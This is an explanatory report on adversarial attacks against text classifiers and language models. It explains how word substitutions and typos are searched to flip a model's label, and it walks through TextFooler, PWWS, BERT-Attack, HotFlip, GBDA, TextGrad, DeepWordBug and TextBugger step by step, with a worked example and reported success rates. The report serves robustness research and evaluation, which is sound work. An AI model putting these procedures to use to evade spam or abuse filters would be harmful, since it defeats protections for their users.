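# Adversarial robustness of language models to word-level and character-level perturbations

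## What is a small change to a text, and when does it count as an attack?

The adversarial robustness of a language model is its ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input in ways that would not mislead a human reader. This report considers small alterations, either word-level changes, which replace a word with a near-synonym, or character-level changes, which add, drop, swap or replace letters. Both kinds can make a text classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail) give the wrong label, and translation systems and the large language models behind chatbots are also vulnerable. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer has not changed.

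Spammers made such inputs long before anyone studied them in neural networks. They misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. In 2004 Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that nearly all data-mining methods assumed nobody was tampering with the data, while a spam filter faces an adversary who learns to defeat it. Their analysis assumed that the adversary knew the filter perfectly. A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and worked out how an attacker could learn enough to evade a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) counts the altered spam of those years as the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters, since a few careful changes fooled the filter and left the message readable. Around 2013 researchers found the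 same flaw in deep neural networks that recognise images, and by 2018 others had found it in neural models of text.

### How a review becomes a label

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) includes the one-line film review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". A sentiment classifier should label the review positive, and it reaches that label in four steps.

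1. The classifier cuts the text into tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary.
2. It looks up an embedding for every token: a vector, typically of a few hundred numbers, that represents the token inside the model.
3. The layers of the network transform these vectors one after another. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, write this as zₖ = hₖ(zₖ₋₁), where z₀ holds the embeddings and hₖ is the k-th layer. The last layer yields the logits, one raw score for each possible label.
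4. The label with the highest logit is the answer. A further function, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities. If the logits were 2.0 for "positive" and −0.5 for "negative", the model would put about 92% on "positive".

Misspelling "beautiful" as "beuatiful" barely affects a human reader, but it changes the tokens the classifier receives. A model with a vocabulary of whole words has no entry for the misspelling and replaces it with a catch-all "unknown" token, losing the most telling word in the review. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, breaks an unfamiliar string into shorter pieces, each with its own embedding. The first layer then receives different vectors, which change the logits, and the label flips if the negative logit becomes the highest, as it does in an example from Pruthi and colleagues. Their BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8% when an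 attacker could make one well-chosen character edit in each review.

### The formal definition

Write f for the model, x for the text, y for its correct answer and B(x) for the perturbation set, meaning all the altered versions of x that the attacker is allowed to use. A text x′ is then an adversarial example for x if

x′ ∈ B(x) and f(x′) ≠ y.

Many researchers add the condition that the model classifies the original text correctly, f(x) = y, because no attack is needed to make it fail on a text it already gets wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this practice varies. Others require only that the model's answer change, f(x′) ≠ f(x). The two definitions are equivalent when the model is right about the original text and the altered text has the same correct answer.

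That last condition is the difficult one. If B(x) contained a version of the review with "dreadful" in place of "beautiful", a model that switched to "negative" would be correct, but the formula would still count it as fooled. Only human readers can judge whether a set is free of such cases, and researchers disagree about how well the popular sets meet this condition.

The usual word-level set comes from synonym lists. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) give each word of the text a list of permitted words that includes the word itself, and B(x) is the set of all texts made by picking one word from each list. In their example, an attacker may change "best" to "better", "made" to "delivered" and "films" to "movies", separately or all at once. Each list holds the word's nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors that keeps opposites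 far apart, excluding those that a language model scores as implausible in context. These neighbours are not always synonyms, since "better" is plainly a weaker word than "best".

The usual measure of character-level change is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the least number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of "Helo", which is at distance 1 from "Hello", and "Haloo", which is at distance 2. The perturbation set is then every string within some distance k of the original. Papers count edits differently, which makes their budgets hard to compare. "Beuatiful" is two edits away from "beautiful" by Levenshtein distance, but Pruthi and colleagues count a swap of neighbouring letters as one. They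 also let the attacker change only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, because psycholinguists have found that people can read words with jumbled inner letters if the first and last letters stay in place. Huang and colleagues only let the attacker replace a character with one next to it on the keyboard.

### Why text is harder to handle than images

Most of the theory comes from work on images, where an input is a grid of numbers. An attacker may change each pixel by up to a set amount, and if that limit is small enough, the altered picture looks identical to the original. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses a limit of 8/256 of the brightness range in several tests. Finding a damaging change is fairly direct. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction to shift each pixel to raise the model's error,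 takes a small step that way, and repeats.

The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) names two obstacles to carrying adversarial attacks over to text. The first is that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences. Replacing "good" with "fine" and replacing "good" with "bad" both change one word, but only the second reverses the meaning. The second obstacle is that one cannot take a gradient with respect to a discrete input. An attacker can compute a gradient for a token's embedding, but a step along it usually lands on a vector that belongs to no word, so the gradient is only a hint about which real words to try. Readers can also see every edit, apart from special characters that screens do not draw, so an attacker can at most hope that they do not care about the change.

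The remaining task is to search through combinations of word substitutions, whose number grows quickly with the length of the text. If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten synonyms, there are 11 choices for each position, counting the original word, and 11²⁰ (about 7 × 10²⁰) versions of the sentence. A computer testing a million versions per second would need about 21 million years to try them all. Real reviews are longer, and Jia and colleagues calculate that film reviews in the IMDB collection, a standard test set, have a median of 10³¹ permitted versions and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

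Character edits multiply in the same way. A text of n characters has 2n + 1 places to edit (each character, and each gap before, between and after them), and at every place one can put any character of the alphabet or nothing. The review above has 60 characters. With the 95 printable characters of an English keyboard that gives at most 121 × 96 = 11,616 versions one edit away, and up to about 137 million within two edits. Tighter rules shrink the set without changing the pattern, as the largest sets that Huang and colleagues met in their test data show:

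| Texts and permitted change | Up to 1 change | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, synonyms | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| Short film reviews, keyboard typos | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| News items, keyboard typos | 722 | 260,282 | not computed |

### Noise, typing errors and the worst case

Not every altered text is an attack. Random noise changes characters without regard to the model or the keyboard. Ordinary typing errors follow patterns. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, leaving one out and adding a stray space. A worst-case change may look exactly like a typing error, but someone has searched the perturbation set B(x) for the version that does the most damage. A test with noise or typos measures the model's average accuracy over B(x). Under Pruthi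 and colleagues' definition of worst-case robustness, the model gets credit for a text only if it is right on every member of B(x).

These two quantities can differ greatly. Huang and colleagues describe a model that correctly labels "you've seen them a million times" as negative but switches to positive when "seen" becomes "sern". With up to three keyboard typos, this sentence has 2,951 versions. If only one of them fooled the model, a careless typist would produce it about once in 3,000 tries, while an attacker who could test them all would always find it. Random testing is generally a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that for a system that fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

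Typos chosen by a search have harmed language models more than random typos. Gan and colleagues put four typos into each question of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, solved 39.9% of the clean questions, 40.3% with randomly placed typos and 29.8% with typos chosen by a search. For the similar-sized Mistral-7B, the figures were 43.7%, 39.2% and 27.1%, so random typos did some harm there too. The choice of replacement matters as well as the choice of where to edit. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the same tokens twice, once with replacements suggested by gradients and once with random ones, and the guided replacements did more harm in all six small models they tried. They also found that keyboard typos changed GPT-2's output less than uniformly random characters did. With 30% of characters altered,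 its continuation differed from its usual output by 0.80 for typos and 0.88 for random characters, on an edit-distance scale from 0 to 1.

Language models are not always robust to ordinary noise either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) measured how random typos affect open models that sort user requests by purpose. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy on clean text, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy and the others lost between 6.9 and 26. The most accurate model on clean text lost almost nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These figures come from a single random draw of typos, so the exact ranking may not hold.

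### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

How well a search goes depends on what the attacker can see. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients. A score-based attack, such as the word-substitution attack TextFooler from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), uses only the model's outputs, including its confidence scores. The scores show progress, so the attacker can keep an edit that lowers the model's confidence from 92% to 70% even though it has not flipped the label. In a hard-label attack, such as *LimeAttack* (2023), the attacker sees only the final answer and so learns nothing from most single edits. Some attackers need no access to the target during the search. Gan and colleagues chose typos against Mistral-7B and then gave the misspelled questions to the larger Vicuna-33B, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 38.2% to 26.4% with four edits.

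Researchers report the outcome of an attack with a few measures. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives them for a BERT news classifier attacked with TextFooler. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test texts the model classified correctly, was 94.5%. Accuracy under attack, the share it still classified correctly after TextFooler had tried to alter the texts, was 19.1%. The attack success rate was 79.6%. This is the share of attacked texts for which the attack made the model's answer wrong, usually counting only texts the model had first classified correctly. Calculating it from the two accuracies gives nearly the same figure: (94.5 − 19.1) / 94.5 = 79.8%. The attack needed 317 queries to the model per text on average.

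These numbers are hard to interpret without the limits on the attacker. Li and colleagues allowed changes to at most 30% of the words in a news item, with at most 50 candidate replacements per word and a minimum score for similarity of meaning. They also capped queries at 50 times the number of words, or about 2,200 for an average item. With looser limits, the same model would have had lower accuracy under attack.

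Accuracy under attack can also overstate a model's robustness, because a search can miss adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues measured this gap using perturbation sets small enough to check every version of each text. Their ordinary character-level classifier of short film reviews had a clean accuracy of 79.8%. With up to three keyboard typos allowed, accuracy fell to 36.5% under HotFlip, a white-box attack that picks replacements by gradient, and to 10.3% when they tried every permitted version. For larger sets, only a proof can guarantee robustness. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts on which the model is right and is proved to stay right for every member of the perturbation set. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

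### Why a defence must face an adaptive attack

A spelling corrector placed in front of the classifier to look up each word in a dictionary would repair "sern" and stop the old attack, but it would miss typos that form real words. Huang and colleagues found a review whose label flipped because of such a typo, when "choose your reaction" became "choose tour reaction". An attacker who knew about the corrector would search only among typos of this kind. That is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and Carlini and colleagues argue that a test without one is of very limited use. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, which is to assume that the enemy knows how the system works. Showing that a defence works is harder than breaking it, because one successful attack is enough to break it.

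A defence can defeat standard attacks without removing any adversarial examples. Under gradient masking, a defence hides the signal that guides an attack's search, for instance by adding a step through which no useful gradient passes. The attack then fails to find adversarial examples that still exist, and the defender records a high accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of masking, such as gradient-free attacks outperforming gradient-based ones, or random sampling finding adversarial examples where a gradient search found none. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, found that seven relied on gradient masking, and broke six of those completely and one partly. Evaluations were still inadequate two years later, when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied thirteen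 newer defences. Most of the inventors had already run adaptive attacks, but the researchers broke all thirteen defences with better-fitted ones.

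## How do attackers find word substitutions that change a model's answer?

Every word-substitution attack needs a way to pick the word to change, a supply of possible replacements, constraints that rule out unsuitable ones, and a search procedure that decides what to try next. Most published attacks differ from one another in only one or two of these parts. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents a software library that rebuilds 16 published attacks from shared parts. It treats picking the word as part of the search and adds a goal function, which tests whether an attack has succeeded. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Half of these attacks rank the words by importance and then replace them one at a time, and six draw replacements from the same collection of word vectors. A survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural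 Language Processing* (2021), sorts attacks by the same components.

When attacks share parts, researchers can compare them fairly by changing one part at a time. Without such a test, they can't tell whether an attack has a higher success rate because its search is better or because it allows replacements that an older attack would have rejected.

### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019, became the standard baseline. This score-based attack proceeds as follows.

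1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. This drop is the word's importance. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in confidence in the new label.
2. Sort the words by importance and drop stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.
3. For the most important word left, collect up to 50 nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors designed for finding synonyms. Each must have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original word. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.)
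4. Keep only candidates with the same part of speech.
5. Put each candidate into the sentence and compare the result with the original, using a model that turns whole sentences into vectors. Discard candidates whose sentence similarity falls below a threshold.
6. Query the target model with the rest. If any of them changes the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers confidence in the correct label the most, and go back to step 3 with the next word.

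Take the review "The acting is consistently superb", with invented scores. The model gives "positive" 0.96 and "negative" 0.04. The attacker deletes each word:

| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| consistently | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| acting | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| the | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.97 | −0.01 |

Deleting "superb" changes the label, so its importance has two terms, (0.96 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.04) = 1.12, and the attacker starts with that word. The part-of-speech filter removes "superbly". Suppose that four candidates pass all the checks: "brilliant" (0.95), "excellent" (0.94), "magnificent" (0.71) and "splendid" (0.63). None brings the confidence below 0.5, so the attacker keeps "splendid", which lowers it the most, and moves on to "consistently". Two candidates pass the checks for this word, and both change the label: "steadily" (0.44)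 and "invariably" (0.47). The sentence with "invariably" is closer to the original, so the attacker chooses it, and the model labels the final sentence, "The acting is invariably splendid", negative. The attack took 12 queries: one for the original, five for deletions and six for candidates.

This search is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step and never goes back. The four candidates for "superb" and two for "consistently" allow 14 altered versions of the review, of which the attacker tried six. If both pairings with "splendid" had failed, "magnificent" might still have worked with "steadily", but the attacker would never have tested that pair.

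On IMDB film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. It changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in a review of average length, and made about 1,134 queries per review. The accuracy of a recurrent network, an older type of model, fell from 89.8% to 0.3%. These results are too old to indicate how current models perform, but they showed that pretraining on large amounts of text had not removed this vulnerability to word substitutions.

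Jin and colleagues also tested parts of the attack separately. When they replaced randomly chosen words instead of the important ones, and held the share of changed words fixed, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% rather than 11.5% on short film reviews, and 80.8% rather than 12.5% on news items. Most of the attack's effect therefore came from choosing which words to replace. The sentence-similarity check mattered less. Without it, accuracy on IMDB fell a little further, to 11.2%, and the attack needed 884 queries.

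### Better ways to choose the word

Deleting a word shows how much the model relies on it, but an important word may have no damaging synonym. PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, takes both into account. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, measure two quantities for each word i. Its saliency Sᵢ is the fall in the correct label's probability when an "unknown" token takes the word's place. ΔPᵢ is the fall caused by the word's most damaging synonym in WordNet, a lexical database of English. The attacker then replaces words in descending order of

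Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

until the label changes. The softmax flattens the differences in saliency. A word with saliency 0.3 gets only e^0.3, or 1.35, times the weight of a word with saliency zero, so the order depends mostly on ΔP.

The original PWWS attack can also swap a name for another of the same type, such as one place for another. TextAttack's PWWS recipe uses only WordNet synonyms, so results reported as PWWS may come from somewhat different attacks.

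PWWS cut the accuracy of a small convolutional network on IMDB reviews from 86.6% to 5.5%. Replacing words in the order they appear, with the best synonym for each, cut accuracy nearly as far, to 10.0%, but changed 15.1% of the words, compared with 3.8% for PWWS. This helps to explain the random-order test of TextFooler, because an attacker needs a good ranking of words only when the number of changes is limited. The difference was smaller for a recurrent network on the same reviews, where plain word order replaced 4.3% of the words and PWWS replaced 3.4%.

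Attackers can also rank words with methods from research on explaining models. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) ranked words with SHAP, which uses game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the input's words. They tested five BERT-type models on classifying the sentiment of Arabic tweets. Their word-level attacks, which included changes to conjunctions, lowered accuracy by up to 58%.

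### Searching with a population of texts

Attackers can address the weaknesses of greedy search by keeping many altered texts at once. Alzantot and colleagues introduced one such method, a genetic attack, in 2018, and *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes its two operations. Mutation picks a random word and replaces it with whichever synonym most lowers the attacked model's confidence in the correct label, considering only synonyms that a language model accepts in that context. Crossover combines two altered texts by taking the word at each position from one or the other at random. If one text contains "splendid" and the other "invariably", the combined text may contain both. The attacker repeats these steps until one of the texts fools the model.

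*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) uses particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on flocking birds. Each "particle" is one altered version of the text, and the attack runs 60 of them for up to 20 rounds. In each round, a particle may copy words from its own best version so far or from the best version found by the whole swarm. The best version is the one for which the model gives the wrong label the highest probability. Each position in a particle has a velocity, a number that sets the probability of copying the word there. Early rounds favour the particle's own best version, which spreads the search out, and later rounds favour the swarm's best. Random mutations add new words, but they become less likely as more words differ from the original, and they stop once half do.

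The replacements in this attack come from HowNet, a database that describes word meanings with about 2,000 basic units called sememes. One word may replace another if they have senses with the same sememes. HowNet covers words that have no synonyms in WordNet, including many proper nouns. With this larger set of replacements and the swarm search, Zang and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against a recurrent network on IMDB. That figure alone does not separate the effect of the search from that of the extra words.

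### Replacements from a language model

A synonym list can offer words that don't fit the sentence, because it doesn't take context into account. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) give the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a list might offer "broke" for "poor" although "terrible" would fit. Their attack, *BAE*, gets its candidates from BERT, which was trained to fill in hidden words and so can suggest ones that suit the context. BAE hides an important word, takes BERT's 50 most likely replacements, and filters them by part of speech and similarity to the original sentence. It can also insert a new word by having BERT fill a gap next to an existing word.

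*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to generate candidate substitutes without masking the word to be replaced. This keeps the candidates closer to the original word. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Leaving the words unmasked also saves computation, because a single pass through BERT yields candidates for every position. When BERT splits a word into t pieces, K suggestions for each piece give K^t combinations, which the attack ranks by their plausibility under BERT.

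A substitute that fits the sentence can still change its meaning. For "the food was good", BERT may well suggest replacing "good" with "bad". BAE relies on its similarity filter to catch these substitutes, and BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms when the task is sentiment classification.

Li and colleagues compared their attack with TextFooler and the genetic attack on BERT classifiers, which had scored 90.9% on film reviews and 94.2% on news before any attack:

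| Attack | Film reviews: accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries | News: accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |

The genetic attack appears to perform poorly here, but its film-review figure comes from only 50 texts, compared with 1,000 for the others, and each attack used its own candidate substitutions and constraints. BERT-Attack improves on TextFooler most clearly in efficiency. It used well under half as many queries on film reviews and changed fewer words.

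Contextual candidates do not always make a stronger attack. When Garg and Ramakrishnan ran BAE with replacements only, it left a BERT classifier at 46% accuracy on IMDB, while TextFooler left it at 32%. They suspect that BERT's suggestions disturb a BERT classifier less because the two models started from the same parameters. When BAE replaced a word and then inserted another beside it, accuracy fell to 16%. TextFooler's 32% is much higher than its 13.6% in the table above, but it was measured on a different classifier and with a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.8.

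An attacker can replace BERT in this design by prompting a large language model for words that fit the gap and keep the meaning. The ranking, filters and search stay the same.

### Estimating the damage from a gradient

All the attacks described so far query the model once for each candidate replacement. An attacker with access to the model's gradients can instead estimate the effect of every possible replacement at once. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method mainly for changing characters, but it works the same way for any token.

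Let J be the model's loss, a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in the correct answer. A model can represent the token at position i as a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 in the place of that token and 0 everywhere else in the vocabulary. Replacing token a with token b adds a vector v to it, with −1 in a's place and +1 in b's. For a small change, the loss changes by approximately the gradient times the change, so

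ΔJ ≈ ∇J · v = ∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a).

The one-hot vector affects the loss only by selecting an embedding. Write e(a) and e(b) for the embeddings of the two tokens, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i. By the chain rule, ∂J/∂xᵢ(b) = e(b) · g, and likewise for a. Therefore

ΔJ ≈ (e(b) − e(a)) · g.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with e(a) = (0.2, 0.5) and g = (1.5, −0.5). A candidate at (0.6, 0.3) differs from a by (0.4, −0.2), so the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. For a candidate at (0.1, 0.9), it predicts a fall of 0.35. One run of the model and one gradient computation provide g for every position, and scoring each candidate then takes only a subtraction and a dot product. Without the gradient, a single round of replacements in a 20-word text with ten candidates per word would take 200 queries.

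To make several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the few best partial solutions at each step, and recomputes the gradients after each change. *OutFlip* (2021) applies the same gradient-based estimate to whole words to generate training sentences that fall outside a classifier's known categories.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes because it assumes the loss changes linearly from e(a), and e(b) may be too far away for that to hold. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, trying the actual synonyms on the model worked better than choosing them by gradient. A baseline that picked WordNet synonyms by the gradient estimate reduced the convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB to 37.4%. Querying the model with the actual synonyms, replacing words in the order they appeared in the text, reduced it to 10.0%.

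Constraints on the substitutions also make attacks succeed less often. Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to a word-level sentiment classifier and required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. With one or two replacements per text, they found only 41 adversarial examples, covering 2% of the texts the classifier had labeled correctly.

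### Making word choice continuous

Two later attacks apply the small, repeated gradient steps of image attacks to text. They search over word probabilities, which can change smoothly, and then convert the result back into real words.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes a gradient-based distributional attack, or GBDA. It keeps a table Θ with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities π, with most of the probability initially on the original token. The attacker can feed these probabilities to the target model by replacing each token's embedding with a weighted average of embeddings, Σⱼ πⱼ e(j). With 70% on "superb" and 30% on "splendid", the input is a point 30% of the way from the embedding of "superb" to that of "splendid".

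An attack that works on such blends may fail on real text, however. GBDA therefore adds random noise Gᵢⱼ to the table and sharpens the result, a technique called the Gumbel-softmax:

π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + Gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + Gᵢᵥ)/T).

As the temperature T approaches zero, each row comes close to a random draw of one token, but the formula still has a gradient with respect to Θ. The attack takes 100 gradient steps to minimise the sum of three terms. The first is the margin by which the correct label's logit exceeds the next highest, the second is how improbable the text is under a language model, and the third is how far the text's meaning departs from the original, as measured by another model. The last two terms replace synonym lists and filters. They penalise tokens without banning any, so any token in the vocabulary can appear if it lowers the first term by more than it raises the other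 two. The attacker then draws up to 100 discrete texts from the probabilities and stops at the first that fools the model.

GBDA cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 93.0% to 3.0%. It allows substitutions that change a sentence's meaning, such as changing "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value". Adapting it can also take a lot of computation. *SPARTA* (2025) still used GBDA as its white-box baseline for testing models that mark out the part of an image a sentence describes, and finding good settings for it took about 31 hours on 24 data-centre graphics processors.

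TextGrad keeps a fixed list of candidates, which a masked language model such as BERT supplies, and makes the choice among them continuous. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, give each position i a number zᵢ between 0 and 1, the probability of changing it, and give each candidate j at that position a probability uᵢⱼ. The zᵢ may add up to at most k, the number of changes allowed, and the candidates' probabilities at each position must add up to 1. Each round has three steps:

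1. Draw 20 altered texts at random according to these probabilities, and run the model on them.
2. Average the gradients of the attack's loss over the 20 texts, and move z and u a short way in the direction that lowers it. The loss is again a margin between logits, with a penalty for unnatural wording.
3. Move z and u to the nearest values that satisfy the limits.

TextGrad computes its gradients at real texts, so it avoids GBDA's gap between blends of words and actual words. It also chooses which words to replace and their replacements together, whereas TextFooler sets the order of positions before trying any replacements.

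Hou and colleagues ran a comparison that isolates the search. They gave a greedy attack the same candidates as TextGrad and attacked a BERT sentiment classifier with different limits on the share of words changed. The attack success rates were:

| Attack | Up to 5% of words | Up to 15% | Up to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 14.6% | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| Greedy search, TextGrad's candidates | 18.0% | 68.5% | 87.8% |
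| TextGrad | 31.6% | 77.7% | 93.5% |

The better search gave the largest relative improvement when the attacker could change very little. HotFlip succeeded only 56.1% of the time at the 25% limit, so gradients became useful for word substitution only when the search used them better. TextGrad took 3.7 seconds per text, compared with 11.4 for GBDA and 1.0 for TextFooler.

The choice of attack matters even more when the target has a defence. One BERT model in these tests had been trained with ASCC, which perturbs embeddings during training. GBDA succeeded on only 27.7% of the sentiment texts, while TextFooler, which uses no gradients, succeeded on 83.5% and TextGrad on 92.0%. Testing with GBDA alone would therefore have made the defence look stronger than it was. The gap between GBDA and TextFooler suggests gradient masking, though TextGrad's success shows that the model's gradients still contained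 useful information.

### Searching without scores

Many deployed systems, such as a social network's filter for abusive posts, return only a decision, so the attacker has no scores for ranking words or comparing replacements.

*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) recovers some of the missing signal by querying parts of the text. For example, a model might label a three-sentence review positive when, on their own, the first two sentences are labeled positive and the third negative. The attacker joins the first sentence to the third and queries the model with the pair. If the label is positive, the first sentence outweighs the third, so the attacker prioritizes it. If no single sentence can do this, the attacker tries combinations. The attacker then ranks words within the important sentences by part of speech, putting adjectives ahead of adverbs for sentiment.

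The attacker then uses the same fragments to measure progress. A synonym that makes the model label the first sentence negative on its own, or label the pair negative, is worth keeping even if the whole review remains positive. Once the full review changes label, the attacker undoes every unnecessary replacement. The method assumes that sentences contribute to the label roughly additively, and it cannot measure progress this way on a one-sentence text, where the only fragment is the text itself.

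The attack cut the accuracy of every model tested, including BERT, by more than 50 percentage points, and changed about 3% of the words in IMDB reviews. It can take a lot of computation because the number of combinations to try doubles with each additional sentence that supports the original label. Ten such sentences have 1,023 combinations, and twenty have about a million. An attacker has to try them all only in the worst case, but long texts can become impractical to attack.

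Attackers can also search on a different model. Guo and colleagues optimised GBDA's table of probabilities against a GPT-2 model they had trained for the same task. They then drew up to 1,000 texts from the table and submitted them to a BERT classifier until one changed its label. On IMDB, this reduced BERT's accuracy from 93.0% to 8.5% with an average of 116 queries, about a tenth of what TextFooler needs with access to scores. The target system's owner sees only these queries. The count excludes the work on GPT-2, which involved 100 rounds of ten sampled texts each, and the attacker must have suitable data to train the stand-in model.

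This result depends on repeated sampling. Jin and colleagues took finished TextFooler examples that had fooled BERT on IMDB and showed each one once to a recurrent network, which still labelled 85.1% of them correctly. GBDA's attacker can instead keep drawing new versions until one works. Relaxing the penalty on changes of meaning reduced the number of draws needed but made the edits more aggressive.

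## How do attackers find damaging typos and invisible character changes?

An attacker who makes typos can use any string that a person reads as the original word but that gives the model a different input. One wrong letter is often enough, so the attacker doesn't need a list of synonyms.

BERT's tokeniser has a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, some of them whole words and others pieces that can continue a word. It splits each word from the left, taking the longest entry that matches and then doing the same with whatever remains. "Beautiful" is an entry, so it becomes a single token, with an embedding that the model has learnt from many sentences. A stray letter at the end does limited harm, because "beautifull" becomes "beautiful" plus a leftover "l". A swap near the start, as in "beuatiful", does more harm because the long entry no longer matches. If the longest matching entries were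 "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful", the classifier would receive four embeddings learnt from unrelated words, and every later token would move three places along.

A whole-word model maps almost every typo to its "unknown" token, because there are about 8 billion seven-letter strings and a typical dictionary has at most 50,000 words.

### Rank the words, then misspell them

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, a score-based attack that ranks a text's words by importance and misspells the top ones. The paper tested several ways of ranking. One replaces each word with the "unknown" token and measures the change in the model's output, which PWWS later used as saliency. Two others suit recurrent networks, which read a text in order. In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head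 score of "favorite" is the difference in the model's output between "This is definitely my favorite" and "This is definitely my". The tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant" alone. A combined score adds the two, with a weight on the tail.

The attacker then works down the ranking and makes one random typo in each word until the edit budget runs out. The typo may be a swap ("Comptuer"), a substitution ("Computnr"), a deletion ("Compter") or an insertion ("Comnputer"). DeepWordBug never checks whether each typo helped, so the number of queries stays roughly proportional to the length of the text.

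Using the tail score and up to 30 edits per text, DeepWordBug cut the accuracy of a word-level recurrent network by an average of 68% across eight datasets, compared with 7% for misspelling random words. Against a convolutional network that reads single characters, the "unknown" ranking did best, at 49%, while the head score did no better than random choice (both about 11%). A convolutional network does not read from left to right, so there is little reason to expect a score based on reading order to work on it. The type of typo mattered much less than the choice of word, as expected when almost all misspellings turn into the same token.

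Thirty edits is a large budget, however, because the news items in these tests averaged 41 words. An attacker making one typo per word could misspell nearly three quarters of an item. A person might still follow the text but would almost certainly notice the typos.

TextBugger does check its typos. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, designed it for commercial services, where every query costs time or money. It first submits each sentence separately, drops those whose label differs from that of the whole text, and starts with the sentence in which the model is most confident. Within that sentence it ranks words by deleting them, as TextFooler later did. For each important word it then prepares five "bugs". For "foolish" they are:

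- a space inside the word ("f oolish")
- a missing letter ("folish")
- two swapped letters ("fooilsh")
- a look-alike or neighbouring key ("fo0lish")
- a related word ("silly")

The attacker tries all five and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. The attack stops when the label changes or when a sentence-similarity model rates the text as too different from the original.

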